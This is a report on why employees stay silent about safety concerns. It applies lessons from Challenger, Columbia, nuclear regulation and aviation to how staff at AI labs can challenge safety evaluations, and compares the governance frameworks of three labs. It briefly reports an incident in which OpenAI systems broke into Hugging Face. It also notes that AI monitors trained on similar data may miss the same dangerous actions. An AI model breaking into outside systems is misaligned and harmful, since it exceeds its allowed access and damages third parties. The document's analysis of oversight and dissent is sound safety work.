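Punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion, came up in only 22.5% of the interviews. More people feared being labeled a "troublemaker" or "complainer" (30%) or damaging a working relationship (27.5%). Milliken and colleagues suggested that a label could do lasting harm because coworkers who think of someone as a troublemaker trust her less and leave her out of discussions. She then finds it harder to get their help, her work suffers, and the poor work seems to confirm the label.

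An evaluator at an AI lab would be exposed to this because she needs model builders to explain odd results and help her find computing time. If they decide she is difficult, they can answer her messages last, and she would have trouble proving that anyone had punished her.

Some people stay silent without feeling afraid. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, reported four studies of the beliefs people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or improper. In the first, interviews at a large corporation suggested that these beliefs kept employees from making even suggestions meant to help the company. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes the paper's observation that people may experience their reluctance as "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than as fear. An employee who feels that way could truthfully say on a survey that she isn't afraid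 to speak.

The beliefs come down to five unspoken rules, which Agility Visual illustrates with sample thoughts:

- Whoever designed a process will take offence if someone suggests changing it.
- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should raise a problem with the boss in front of people above the boss.
- Nobody should surprise the boss with criticism in front of the group.
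- Speaking up harms a career.

According to a short blog summary, *Implicit voice theories* (2012) found that considering people's implicit beliefs about speaking up significantly improved the researchers' ability to explain silence.

The rule that people need solid data before they speak up would feel natural in a research lab, where people admire rigour. But an evaluator who suspects that one attempt per task was too few can't have solid data until somebody reruns the test. If she follows the rule, she will keep quiet until after the launch. A manager can counter the rule by asking, before each decision, what might be wrong with the result and saying that nobody needs evidence yet. A written policy that invites concerns would probably do less. Drawing on Detert and Edmondson, *‘Be a Model, Not a Critic’* notes that employees deciding whether to speak typically follow their own self-protective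 rules rather than formal systems.

People who do fear punishment need protection they can see working. They will learn more from seeing a colleague promoted the year after delaying a launch over a false alarm than from a promise in the staff handbook. Some people in Milliken's study had learned to keep quiet from their own bad experiences, and others from seeing what happened to colleagues. People presumably learn from their own and their colleagues' good experiences too, though more slowly.

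It is hard to say how often the fear is justified. The review *Voice Echoes* notes that research on speaking up goes back 50 years, but that scholars have only recently begun to study what happens afterwards to the people who do it. Milliken and colleagues thought some employees exaggerate the danger, because frightened people remember frightening examples more easily. If so, a lab could reassure staff by telling them what happened to the last twenty people who objected. If the fears are accurate, that record would confirm them, so the lab would first have to change how its managers behave.

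### Warnings cost more than suggestions

Researchers call it promotive voice when someone suggests an improvement, such as adding harder tasks to the next test, and prohibitive voice when someone warns of harm, such as by saying that a test is too weak to justify Thursday's launch. Warnings matter more than suggestions just before a release.

Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine (2017), in *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms*, combined earlier studies and found that job performance tended to be better among people who suggested more improvements and worse among people who gave more warnings. The two kinds of speaking up also differed in how they related to psychological safety, leaders' openness and several other conditions. A lab whose staff suggest many better tests may therefore still hear few warnings about its existing ones.

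Managers could well mark people down for bringing bad news where their ratings are the measure of performance, but there are other possible explanations for the correlation between giving warnings and lower performance. Employees in a badly run department may perform worse and also have more to warn about. Some people may complain because they are struggling, and others may lose time from their main work by chasing problems. An average across many jobs is also weak evidence about a job that consists of giving warnings, such as safety evaluation.

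Labs have a practical reason to define what good performance means for a safety evaluator. If her manager rates her on how smoothly her tests fit the launch schedule, each warning will count against her, even if nobody intends it to. The manager could instead rate her on whether her reasoning was sound given what she knew at the time, including when she raised a warning and the model turned out to be fine.

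### Belief that speaking is useless

An employee who is safe from punishment may still see no point in speaking up. In Milliken's interviews, a quarter of the people mentioned futility, slightly more than mentioned punishment. One man in the entertainment industry asked "how hard do you push?" when he described superiors who couldn't hear what he told them.

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken made futility central to the theory of organisational silence they published in 2000. They proposed that employees form shared beliefs about speaking up by talking to and watching one another, and may come to agree that it is dangerous, pointless, or both. The silence can then spread to other subjects, since somebody whose concern about staffing went nowhere may not bother to mention a weak test. Their paper didn't test the theory. The later interviews fit it well, but Morrison and Milliken conducted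 those too, so they aren't an independent check.

Many managers seem to share the employees' view. Morrison and Milliken's own summary of the work, NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, cites an Industry Week survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. A junior employee would normally take a concern to one of these supervisors.

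Leike's and Robinson's accounts of leaving OpenAI seem to describe futility more than fear. In Milliken's study, most people who could speak about only some subjects said they could discuss a particular task or project but not wider problems with the organisation. If the same holds at an AI lab, an evaluator may find it much easier to say that a test needs more attempts than to say that the company never leaves enough time for testing.

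When staff stay silent because they think objecting is futile, the remedy is a reasoned reply while the decision can still change, rather than more protection from retaliation. It would also help to show staff a list of past objections and what the lab did about each one. If a lab records 40 objections in a year and changes its plans after six of them, staff can read its answers to the other 34 and judge for themselves whether the objections were weak or management was stubborn.

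Employees may also be right that speaking up changes nothing. If so, a campaign to encourage it will make matters worse, because each employee who speaks up and gets no answer will tell her colleagues.

### Expecting someone else to speak

People can also stay silent because they assume someone else will raise the problem, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. It can happen without fear or cynicism, and a friendly, competent team may be especially prone to it because its members have good reason to trust one another to catch mistakes.

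Suppose ten people at a lab notice the same flaw in an evaluation, and each independently has a 10% chance of raising it. The chance that at least one speaks is 1 − 0.90¹⁰, or about 65%. If each relies a little on the other nine to speak, and the individual chance drops to 3%, the chance that anyone speaks falls to 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. Three people who didn't rely on one another, each with a 10% chance of speaking, would do slightly better, at 27%.

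These probabilities are invented, and it is optimistic to assume that the ten people decide independently. If they all take their cue from the same manager, they will tend to speak or stay silent together. In the extreme case where they always do the same thing, the chance that the lab hears about the flaw is 10%, the same as with one witness, even if nobody stays silent because they expect someone else to speak.

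The remedy is to make one person responsible for reporting problems. Suppose the lab gives one of the ten the job of reporting flaws in that evaluation, and she does so with probability 0.70. The chance that someone reports a flaw then rises to about 77% if the other nine stay at 0.03 each. If they leave everything to her, it is 70%, still higher than when all ten assumed it was someone else's job. She may miss something the others saw, so they need to know that telling her is part of their own work.

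Chamberlin and colleagues provide some indirect support for assigning responsibility to a named person. Among the attitudes to the job and the organisation that they examined, a feeling of responsibility was by far the most important for whether people spoke up. That is a correlation, and a lab can't create the feeling just by naming someone as responsible. The person also needs the time and the data to do the job.

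None of the eight categories of reasons for silence in Milliken's interviews covers relying on a colleague, but this isn't good evidence that it rarely happens. The researchers asked about times when people had felt unable to speak. Someone who thought a colleague was already dealing with the problem wouldn't have felt unable to speak, and might not remember the occasion.

The hospital study began with a case in which an evening nurse found a bag of lidocaine, a heart drug, hanging where a patient should have had heparin, which prevents blood clots. At least six health professionals had been responsible for the patient since the prescription and had failed to notice the error. That is different from noticing an error and staying quiet, but a lab could similarly overestimate how well a result has been checked by counting the people who reviewed it.

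### Misjudging what colleagues think

Ten reviewers are meeting about a launch, and six privately doubt the main test. Each of the six sees nine calm faces and concludes that the others are satisfied, so she hides her own doubt. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. It differs from relying on a colleague to speak up, because each doubter thinks no one else has a concern to raise.

The interviews suggest that people who stay silent often already know their colleagues share their concerns. Of the 34 who had kept a concern to themselves, 26 said that other employees knew about the problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. The researchers counted a yes only if the person gave some evidence, such as what co-workers had said in private, but they didn't check with the co-workers. One woman at an internet consulting firm said, "Everybody knew there was a problem, but people didn't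 speak up," and explained that they didn't think it would make a difference. Those employees would have learned nothing new from being told how many colleagues agreed with them.

People at AI labs may know their colleagues' opinions on one subject but not on another. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his colleagues' messages showed that many already knew they shared his worries about the industry. But an evaluator can know that a colleague fears human extinction without knowing whether that colleague thinks a particular test allowed enough attempts. The colleague may never have mentioned it because both of them assumed the test team had settled the question.

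Discussion alone may not bring out people's doubts. Edmondson cites earlier research in which groups spent most of their discussions on information that everyone already had, and members tended not to share what only they knew. She also distinguishes psychological safety from closeness, because members of a close-knit group can become less willing to disagree. A team that has worked late together for a month to finish an evaluation may get on very well and still be reluctant to disagree.

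When people are reluctant to be the first to raise a concern, a lab can help with little effort by asking each reviewer to write down an answer before the meeting, without seeing anyone else's. The question should be specific, such as "How likely is it that this test understates what the model can do?" The chair then shows everyone the range of answers. If six of the ten reviewers have written "more likely than not", none of them has to be the first to say so, and the group can spend the meeting on the reasons. Anonymous answers would also help people who fear being labelled for their views, though in a group of ten a distinctive phrase may reveal who wrote it.

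The Stain Team, the furniture team that finished wooden parts, had worked out a similar method for itself. When its members weren't sure about the quality of a piece, they sometimes asked workers from outside the team to look at it without telling them what the worry was. If the outsiders pointed to the same fault, the team knew they weren't just agreeing with its judgment. An evaluation team could likewise give a colleague the raw results and the test procedure without its own conclusion, and ask what she would want to check before a launch.

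## What did aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power learn, and does it apply to AI labs?

On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, the engineers who best understood its rocket seals argued for hours against launching. The people they argued with could have stopped the launch but went ahead. In January 2003, engineers asked three times for photographs of possible damage to another shuttle, Columbia, and didn't get them. Fourteen astronauts died in the two accidents. Investigators later published the charts, e-mails and testimony, so outsiders can follow both arguments almost hour by hour. Nobody has published a comparable record of a decision at an AI lab.

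### Challenger: engineers had to prove the launch unsafe

The shuttle's solid rocket boosters were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments against hot gas. From December 1982, NASA classed these seals as parts without a backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. Gas damaged the seals on several flights. After a bad case in 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall center, put a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it six times in a row. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the senior officials responsible for launching Challenger didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

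On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted about 26°F (−3°C) for the launch the next morning. No shuttle had flown with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), and on that flight hot gas had got past the first seal and turned the grease black. Engineers in Utah at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, warned of the danger, and NASA arranged a telephone conference. On the first call, at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time, Judson Lovingood, a manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, heard Thiokol recommending a delay. He advised his boss, Stanley Reinartz, to alert the programme manager in Houston. Reinartz had heard only some questions to look into, and he didn't report them to his superiors.

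The second call began at about 8:45. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of his engineers, explained that rubber hardens in the cold, so sealing the joint would be like pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. Somebody pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight launched at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that far more had leaked on the cold flight. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He and a colleague had been trying to get the relevant data since October.

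Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said that the recommendation appalled him but that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk privately.

The private discussion lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly went through his photographs again and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint on a notepad, but each gave up when he saw he wasn't getting through. Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, said the managers would have to decide, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend launching. At about 11 p.m. a Thiokol manager read the recommendation to NASA. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. Challenger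 broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next morning.

Lund later explained his change of mind to the commission. Thiokol usually had to show Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers had weak evidence that cold made the leaks worse, which would have been enough to stop the launch if Thiokol had needed to prove it safe, but was not enough to prove it unsafe. When an evaluator at an AI lab doubts a test result three days before a launch, the decision likewise depends on whether the lab requires proof that the launch is safe or proof that it is unsafe, even if nobody states the rule.

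Mulloy had reasons to object to a limit of 53°F. It rested largely on one flight, and two tests had suggested that an O-ring would seal at 30°F, though neither used a real joint. Hardy testified that nobody had stopped anyone from making a point. Boisjoly himself said that he'd had his say and that managers had a right to decide after hearing an engineer. But the people who made the final decision in Houston and Washington never learned that there had been an argument. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

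Reinartz's last question was also a poor way to find out whether anyone still disagreed. To object, an engineer in Utah would have had to contradict his own company in front of its customer, minutes after his bosses had overruled him.

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the decision for years, called the history behind it the "normalization of deviance". *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an organisation coming to accept a degraded condition as normal because nothing visibly bad follows from it. Leaking gas had first looked like a fault in the seals, but after several flights returned safely, managers treated it as a known condition with a comfortable margin. Boisjoly was part of this too, since one of his charts that night explained why Thiokol had been willing to keep flying in warmer weather.

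The 24 safe flights were weaker evidence than they seemed. Even if each flight had an independent 5% chance of disaster, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row would have been 0.95²⁴, or about 29%.

### Columbia: three requests for a photograph

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds after liftoff, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing at roughly 500 miles per hour. Engineers spotted the strike on film the next day, but no camera had caught the damage clearly. The US military could photograph a shuttle in orbit, so the engineers asked a manager to arrange photographs.

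Two more requests followed on the sixth day of the flight, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. A contractor's manager telephoned NASA on behalf of worried employees. Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the Debris Assessment Team analysing the strike, emailed engineering managers to ask whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

Two NASA managers contacted the military, one the same day and the other the next morning. When Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team running the flight, found out, she asked several colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and none did. She never asked the Debris Assessment Team, which was studying the damage. NASA withdrew the morning request within 90 minutes of making it.

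The team took this as a final refusal, although Ham was partly responding to someone else's request. A contractor's manager had told the other co-chair that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked team members what that meant, most shrugged. The engineers had to show that the damage might be very bad before they could get the pictures they needed to assess it.

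Rocha wrote another e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and reminding his managers of NASA's posters telling staff to speak up if something wasn't safe. He printed it and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it because he didn't want to bypass the chain of command. The next day a Mission Control official offered to pursue the pictures through her own channels. He declined because he thought managers would still have to agree and wouldn't do so without definitive data. Both reasons would be familiar to people who study silence at work.

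On 24 January the team presented its analysis. It had used a computer model called Crater, which Boeing had checked against debris of up to three cubic inches, and the foam was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the wing's protective tiles, but the engineers discounted the result because the model usually overestimated damage from small debris. They reported that they had found no threat to the flight and stressed how uncertain this was. An hour later a manager summarised the findings for the Mission Management Team without showing the charts, though he mentioned "a lot of uncertainty". The board found that nobody at the meeting asked a technical question or asked whether any engineer disagreed. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February.

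The engineers also made a mistake. They concentrated on the tiles, but the foam had broken a panel on the wing's leading edge. Listening more closely to their analysis might therefore have changed little, but a photograph could have corrected the mistake. Ham also believed that nothing could be done about serious damage, and she never had anyone check. Investigators later judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had known about the damage early enough.

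NASA was also short of time. It had promised to launch a part of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004 and had no spare days left in the schedule. The board concluded that managers worried about the foam mostly because it might delay the next flight.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reported that Sally Ride, a former astronaut who served on both the Challenger and Columbia investigations, noticed "echoes" of Challenger in the Columbia accident. NASA had promised to reform after 1986 and did change for a time before drifting back, according to ISHN's *Report finds fatal flaws in NASA's safety culture*. In July 2003 it made another promise, to let anyone raise concerns anonymously. James Oberg, a former flight controller, was unimpressed, saying he had "heard that 17 years ago" in The Seattle Times' *NASA vows to change its culture of silence* (2003).

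These two accidents can't show how much any one feature of the meetings before them added to the risk. Investigators examined those meetings because the shuttles were lost, and nobody has done the same for meetings where managers overruled equally worried engineers and the crew returned safely. Hardy said the Challenger conference was much like earlier discussions of whether to fly. If so, the features that look fatal in hindsight may also have been present before many successful launches, though they could still have been dangerous each time.

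### Four remedies and how they work

After the Columbia accident, the investigators recommended that NASA move technical requirements from the people responsible for the schedule to an independent technical authority. The authority would have its own funding from headquarters and decide on every waiver. Before the Challenger accident, Mulloy had both imposed the constraint on the O-rings and waived it. Under the recommended system, a manager in his position would need a waiver from an engineer whose budget didn't depend on the launch date.

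NASA created independent engineering capacity and returned to flight in July 2005, BTW Media reported. Outside reviewers thought it had met only 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the flight. On that flight, the shuttle again shed a large piece of foam. Before the next launch, in 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety recorded their opposition because they thought more foam could come off. Michael Griffin, who ran the agency, listened to their objections and decided to launch anyway. The two officials accepted his decision, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle.

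The shuttle came back safely, but that doesn't show Griffin was right, just as the 24 flights before Challenger didn't show that the O-rings were sound. This time, though, the person making the decision knew who disagreed and why, and there was a plan in case the dissenters were right.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a formal process for staff to contest its technical positions. An employee first tries to settle the matter informally. If that fails, she submits a written *differing professional opinion*. Managers appoint a small panel of people who weren't involved in the decision, including one from a list she proposes. The panel reports to a senior official, who must give her a written decision, which she can appeal. A related process lets an employee attach her disagreement to a document before the agency approves it.

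Michael Peck, a former senior NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the process in 2013. He argued that, because of new evidence about nearby earthquake faults, the plant should shut down until someone showed it could withstand an earthquake on them. The panel disagreed, and the NRC rejected his appeal in 2014. Peck got a hearing and a set of reasons that other engineers could check, and the plant kept running throughout. A process that takes months suits a long-running dispute about earthquake risk better than a dispute about a launch days away. It also depends on the agency treating people well after they use it, which no procedure can guarantee.

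A common problem in aviation was that junior officers hinted at a danger instead of insisting that the captain act. In December 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem, and ten people died. His crew had mentioned the fuel but hadn't made him act on it. Airlines then developed *crew resource management*, which teaches junior officers that challenging the captain is part of their job. First officers learn to state the problem, propose an action, become more direct if the captain doesn't respond, and take control in an emergency. Captains practise inviting and answering these challenges.

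This makes speaking up much less socially risky. If the airline has taught everyone the same steps, a captain can hear "we have fifteen minutes of fuel, we need to land now" as routine procedure rather than an accusation. Eduardo Salas and other researchers reviewed studies of the training and found that crews liked it and often behaved differently in simulators afterwards. They found much less evidence that it prevents crashes. Crashes are rare, and airlines were improving their aircraft and navigation over the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement in safety came from the training.

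Kroll and colleagues add that a junior pilot's override holds only if the airline has already decided to accept a short-term loss, such as a missed landing slot, to avoid a catastrophe. Without that decision, the training would teach people to raise objections that their employer then punishes.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System lets pilots report safety problems that nobody else saw. In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misread an approach instruction. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake weeks earlier and had told their company, but the warning hadn't reached other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting scheme the next year, but soon realised that pilots would hesitate to report their own mistakes to the body that could take away their licences. Since 1976 the reports have gone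 to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

A pilot, controller or mechanic reports what went wrong to NASA, whose analysts may call back with questions before removing names and identifying details. They send out alerts if they see a hazard. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it normally waives the penalty for someone who reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and the FAA can still record that a violation occurred. These rules formalize a just culture by separating honest error from misconduct in advance.

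People have sent in well over a million reports, so many of them evidently trust the promise. Nobody can tell from the reports how often a given kind of error happens, because reporting is voluntary and publicity can double the number. The system also works best for small events that many crews experience. It would have done little for Boisjoly, because he needed someone to act before morning.

### Can an organisation stay safe for decades?

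In the 1980s Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others began to study organisations that seemed to have far fewer accidents than expected for such dangerous work, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. They called these *high-reliability organisations*. On a carrier's deck, jets land within metres of fuel and explosives, and the crew is young and changes constantly. Yet even a junior sailor can stop a landing if he sees something wrong, and in a crisis officers defer to whoever knows most about the problem. Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe described a "preoccupation with failure", in which people treat a small anomaly as a sign of a possible problem in the whole system, whereas NASA came to accept foam loss and O-ring damage as routine.

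Charles Perrow, a sociologist who had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, doubted that good habits could be enough to prevent serious accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that such accidents are rare but inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and are so tightly linked that a fault spreads before anyone can understand it. He also argued that a new safety device may itself interact unexpectedly with the other parts.

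Scott Sagan tested the two views on the US nuclear forces, whose safety record looked excellent, and found a series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and set off the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring made the wrong alarm sound at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed aircraft believing war had started. An officer stopped them on the runway. Sagan concluded that backups can cause accidents as well as prevent them, and that organisations learn slowly from near misses because the people involved have reasons to hide or reinterpret them.

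Sagan's findings weaken the optimistic view but don't refute it. Roberts and her colleagues chose organisations with good records, so they couldn't tell whether others with the same habits had suffered disasters. Sagan showed that a good record may be partly due to luck. But the officer on the runway did stop the aircraft, and a sceptic has to explain why so many near misses didn't become disasters. Kroll and colleagues take a middle position from the engineer Nancy Leveson. They think an added safeguard helps when its designers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model, but that removing the hazard altogether is better.

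The evidence from ordinary workplaces is more systematic. In a 2009 meta-analysis of workplace safety studies, Michael Christian and colleagues found that groups whose members rated their safety climate higher had fewer accidents and injuries, with a correlation of about −0.39. For one person's own view of the climate, the correlation was only about −0.14. A correlation of −0.39 is substantial for this kind of research, but differences in climate are still associated with only about 15% of the variation in accidents.

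It is less clear whether a poor safety climate causes injuries or injuries worsen the climate. Jeremy Beus and colleagues found in a 2010 meta-analysis that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. People who have just seen a colleague hurt are likely to rate their workplace as less safe. Reporting biases the results the other way, because staff in a good climate report more of their injuries, as the nurses in Edmondson's hospital study seem to have done with drug errors. The real link could therefore be stronger than the surveys suggest.

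In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers, although the company's figures for personal injuries, which are mostly falls, cuts and strains, had been improving. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had mistaken those figures for evidence that its chemical processes were safe. An AI lab could make a similar mistake if it counted rude chatbot answers and treated a falling number as a sign that its models wouldn't break into other companies' computers.

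Leaders may also misjudge their own organisation. NASA officials' briefings to the Columbia investigators about their safety culture "did not reflect reality", according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003). Safety staff had often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis.

### The case for applying this to AI labs

David Robinson, who wrote OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, thinks AI labs should copy nuclear plants and busy airports. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", so that one human error can't lead to disaster. He said OpenAI and its competitors had less redundancy and rigour than power plants, and that a major loss of control over AI would do more harm than a single meltdown.

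Hendrycks and colleagues made a similar case in 2023, and some of their proposals follow directly from Challenger. They would require developers to show that a system is safe before continuing, instead of waiting for someone to show that it is dangerous. They also recommend several independent layers of defence. Roel Dobbe's 2022 chapter on system safety and AI adapts Leveson's methods. He argues that a model that passes its tests can still cause harm through how people, software and institutions use it, so engineers must analyse all of these together.

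Kroll and colleagues reject much of the worry about future superintelligent AI that motivates Robinson and Hendrycks, which puts them on opposite sides of a bitter argument about which harms matter most. But both sides agree that older lessons about safety still apply to AI despite its newness, and they have reached similar conclusions about how organisations fail.

One of their examples, a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank, is closer to a safety evaluation than a rocket is. The bank's risk department found in the test that rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank, and the bank then changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and it collapsed. A lab that gets an alarming score on a test can also either fix the danger or adjust the test, and sometimes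 the test is wrong. Colleagues who can see both the old and new assumptions have a chance of telling whether it was.

Their best evidence that software companies can adopt such habits comes from *site reliability engineering*, the practice that Google and others use to keep large online services running. Its main tool is an "error budget". If a company promises that a service will work 99.9% of the time, the service can fail for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once failures use up that time, the team postpones new features until the service is stable again. Executives can usually override the rule, but they have to explain why in a written review afterwards. An engineer who wants to delay a launch can cite a limit that her bosses accepted months earlier, before they had a launch to protect.

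The comparison is encouraging but limited. Executives have a selfish reason to respect an error budget, because everyone notices when a service goes down and the company loses money within minutes. They may have no such reason to respect a safety threshold, since a model that could help someone make a weapon may look normal on launch day, and most of the damage would fall on outsiders.

### Where the comparison weakens

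Kroll and colleagues warn managers against treating safety culture as something they can install. They borrow the point from the sociologist Susan Silbey, who noticed that engineers tend to think of culture as an operating system. A lab could copy an airline's safety posters, anonymous form and annual survey and get very little from them, just as NASA's posters didn't prevent its accidents. Appointing an official dissenter may not help either. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which people playing devil's advocate had little effect when the others knew they didn't mean it. They argue that a critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and real influence over the decision.

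This is a good argument against adopting one remedy and declaring the problem solved, but a weaker one against any particular remedy. Airlines trained first officers to object before the culture had improved, and the repeated practice may have helped change it. Kroll and colleagues also choose their cases from known disasters, so they can't show how many companies with the same faults never had one.

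Aviation has flight recorders, independent investigators and an agreed definition of a crash, while AI labs have no common definition of an accident and mostly decide for themselves what to publish about one. When OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face noticed and outsiders were able to study the attack. If the same behaviour had stayed inside a test environment, other labs might never have heard of it, just as other airlines didn't hear about the near miss before the 1974 crash. A shared system for confidential reports would help, but rival labs would first have to agree on whom to trust to run it.

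Hazards also change faster at AI labs. Pilots flew the same types of jet for decades, so crews could learn from earlier crews' mistakes. A lab may replace its best model within months, and the new one may fail in ways the old one never did. Detailed checklists will therefore soon be out of date. Rules about who must hear an objection, or who has to prove what, should last longer because they don't depend on how a particular model works.

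Redundancy is harder to achieve than Robinson's comparison suggests. Two pumps in a power plant can have separate power supplies, but if a lab uses one AI model to monitor another and both learned from similar data, they may miss the same problems. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous actions let only 1% through if they fail independently, but 10% if they always miss the same actions. Extra layers can still help, but a lab needs evidence that they fail independently before it counts them as separate safeguards.

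AI labs also face weaker outside pressure. An airline can't fly without a certificate, and a nuclear operator can lose its licence. After Three Mile Island, US nuclear companies also set up a body to inspect one another's plants, partly because they realised that an accident at one could close them all. Kroll and colleagues think the technology industry has recognised this kind of shared interest unevenly at best. AI labs might recognise it after a serious accident, but until then rivalry discourages them from acting on it. The shuttle programme gave in to schedule pressure even without a direct competitor, so the pressure on a lab is probably worse.

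### Learning through gradual release

OpenAI defends releasing models in steps as a way to learn things that can't be learned in a laboratory. A few hundred testers won't think of everything that millions of users will try, and slow harms such as dependence take longer to appear than any test lasts. If a company releases a model to a small group, watches closely and can withdraw it, early problems may stay small. A lab that waited for complete certainty would never release anything. If it eventually stopped waiting, it might release a much more powerful model when neither the public nor its safety staff had any experience with earlier ones.

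Test pilots do something similar. They fly a new aircraft a little faster on each flight, then land so that engineers can read the instruments before the next increase in speed. This works because the first steps are small, the engineers know what they are measuring, and the next flight waits for the results. The argument for gradual release is strongest where a lab meets the same conditions and can undo the harm. It is weak when anyone can download a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall the copies. Gradual release also does nothing about danger before release, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

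NASA also learned in steps, but it drew the wrong lesson from each one. By 2003 it was justifying further flights partly by arguing that foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 missions. The board found that when flights are close together, nobody can be sure of identifying and fixing a problem from one before the next takes off. Robinson made almost the same complaint about OpenAI's launches. A lab that wants to learn from gradual release needs enough time between releases to study what happened, and for anyone who finds a problem to delay the next one.

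## When can staff challenge a safety evaluation before a decision is made?

Staff are most likely to change a decision about a model when the lab has said in advance which result would change it and a specific person must answer their objections before acting. In the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, evaluators advise company leaders, who make the decision. But the frameworks differ in when an objection reaches those leaders and whether anyone records it.

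### From test result to decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise the chief executive, but if it doubts a model's safeguards, it can ask for more evidence or propose stricter conditions for release. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This is sensible because a vague demand for more testing could delay a launch indefinitely, but it favours objectors who can name the exact test they want to rerun.

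OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decision. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), when the company became a public benefit corporation, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that directors would consider only its mission in safety and security decisions. The board should therefore not reject an objection because a delay would cost money. Executives who also have a product to launch presumably settle most objections before they reach the board.

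Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report, and Anthropic then asks other staff to criticize it, especially for weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report and the criticism and make the decision. They then send all of this to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors.

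An employee's written criticism can therefore reach the directors even if the chief executive rejects it, though normally only after he has approved the report. The board and the trust must approve a report themselves only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on comparison with the risks other developers already create.

Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every release. When it releases a significantly more capable model, it publishes a separate analysis. For a model that only its employees use, it has 30 days to publish that analysis after deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The next Risk Report must also discuss whether internal deployments that no report covered at the time still seem reasonable. The company could learn from that review, but it comes too late for an employee to use it to stop one of those deployments.

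At Google DeepMind, staff write a safety case, an argument that safeguards have reduced a model's severe risks to an acceptable level. A "corporate governance body" must review and approve it before general release (Google DeepMind, 2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company later extended these reviews to large internal rollouts of some models. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google (2026). The company added a governance section to its safety framework in April 2026, but *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, called the section thin and criticised the framework's reliance on internal judgment.

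| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | Staff, with outside experts for some deeper studies | Internal experts, with outside testers where appropriate | Staff, with outside parties where appropriate |
| Who reviews the results | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who comment on the draft Risk Report | A corporate governance body |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Launch Review forum, for model releases |
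| Who can overrule | The board | The board and trust can withhold approval when comparisons with rivals are central | Nobody named in the 2025 summary |
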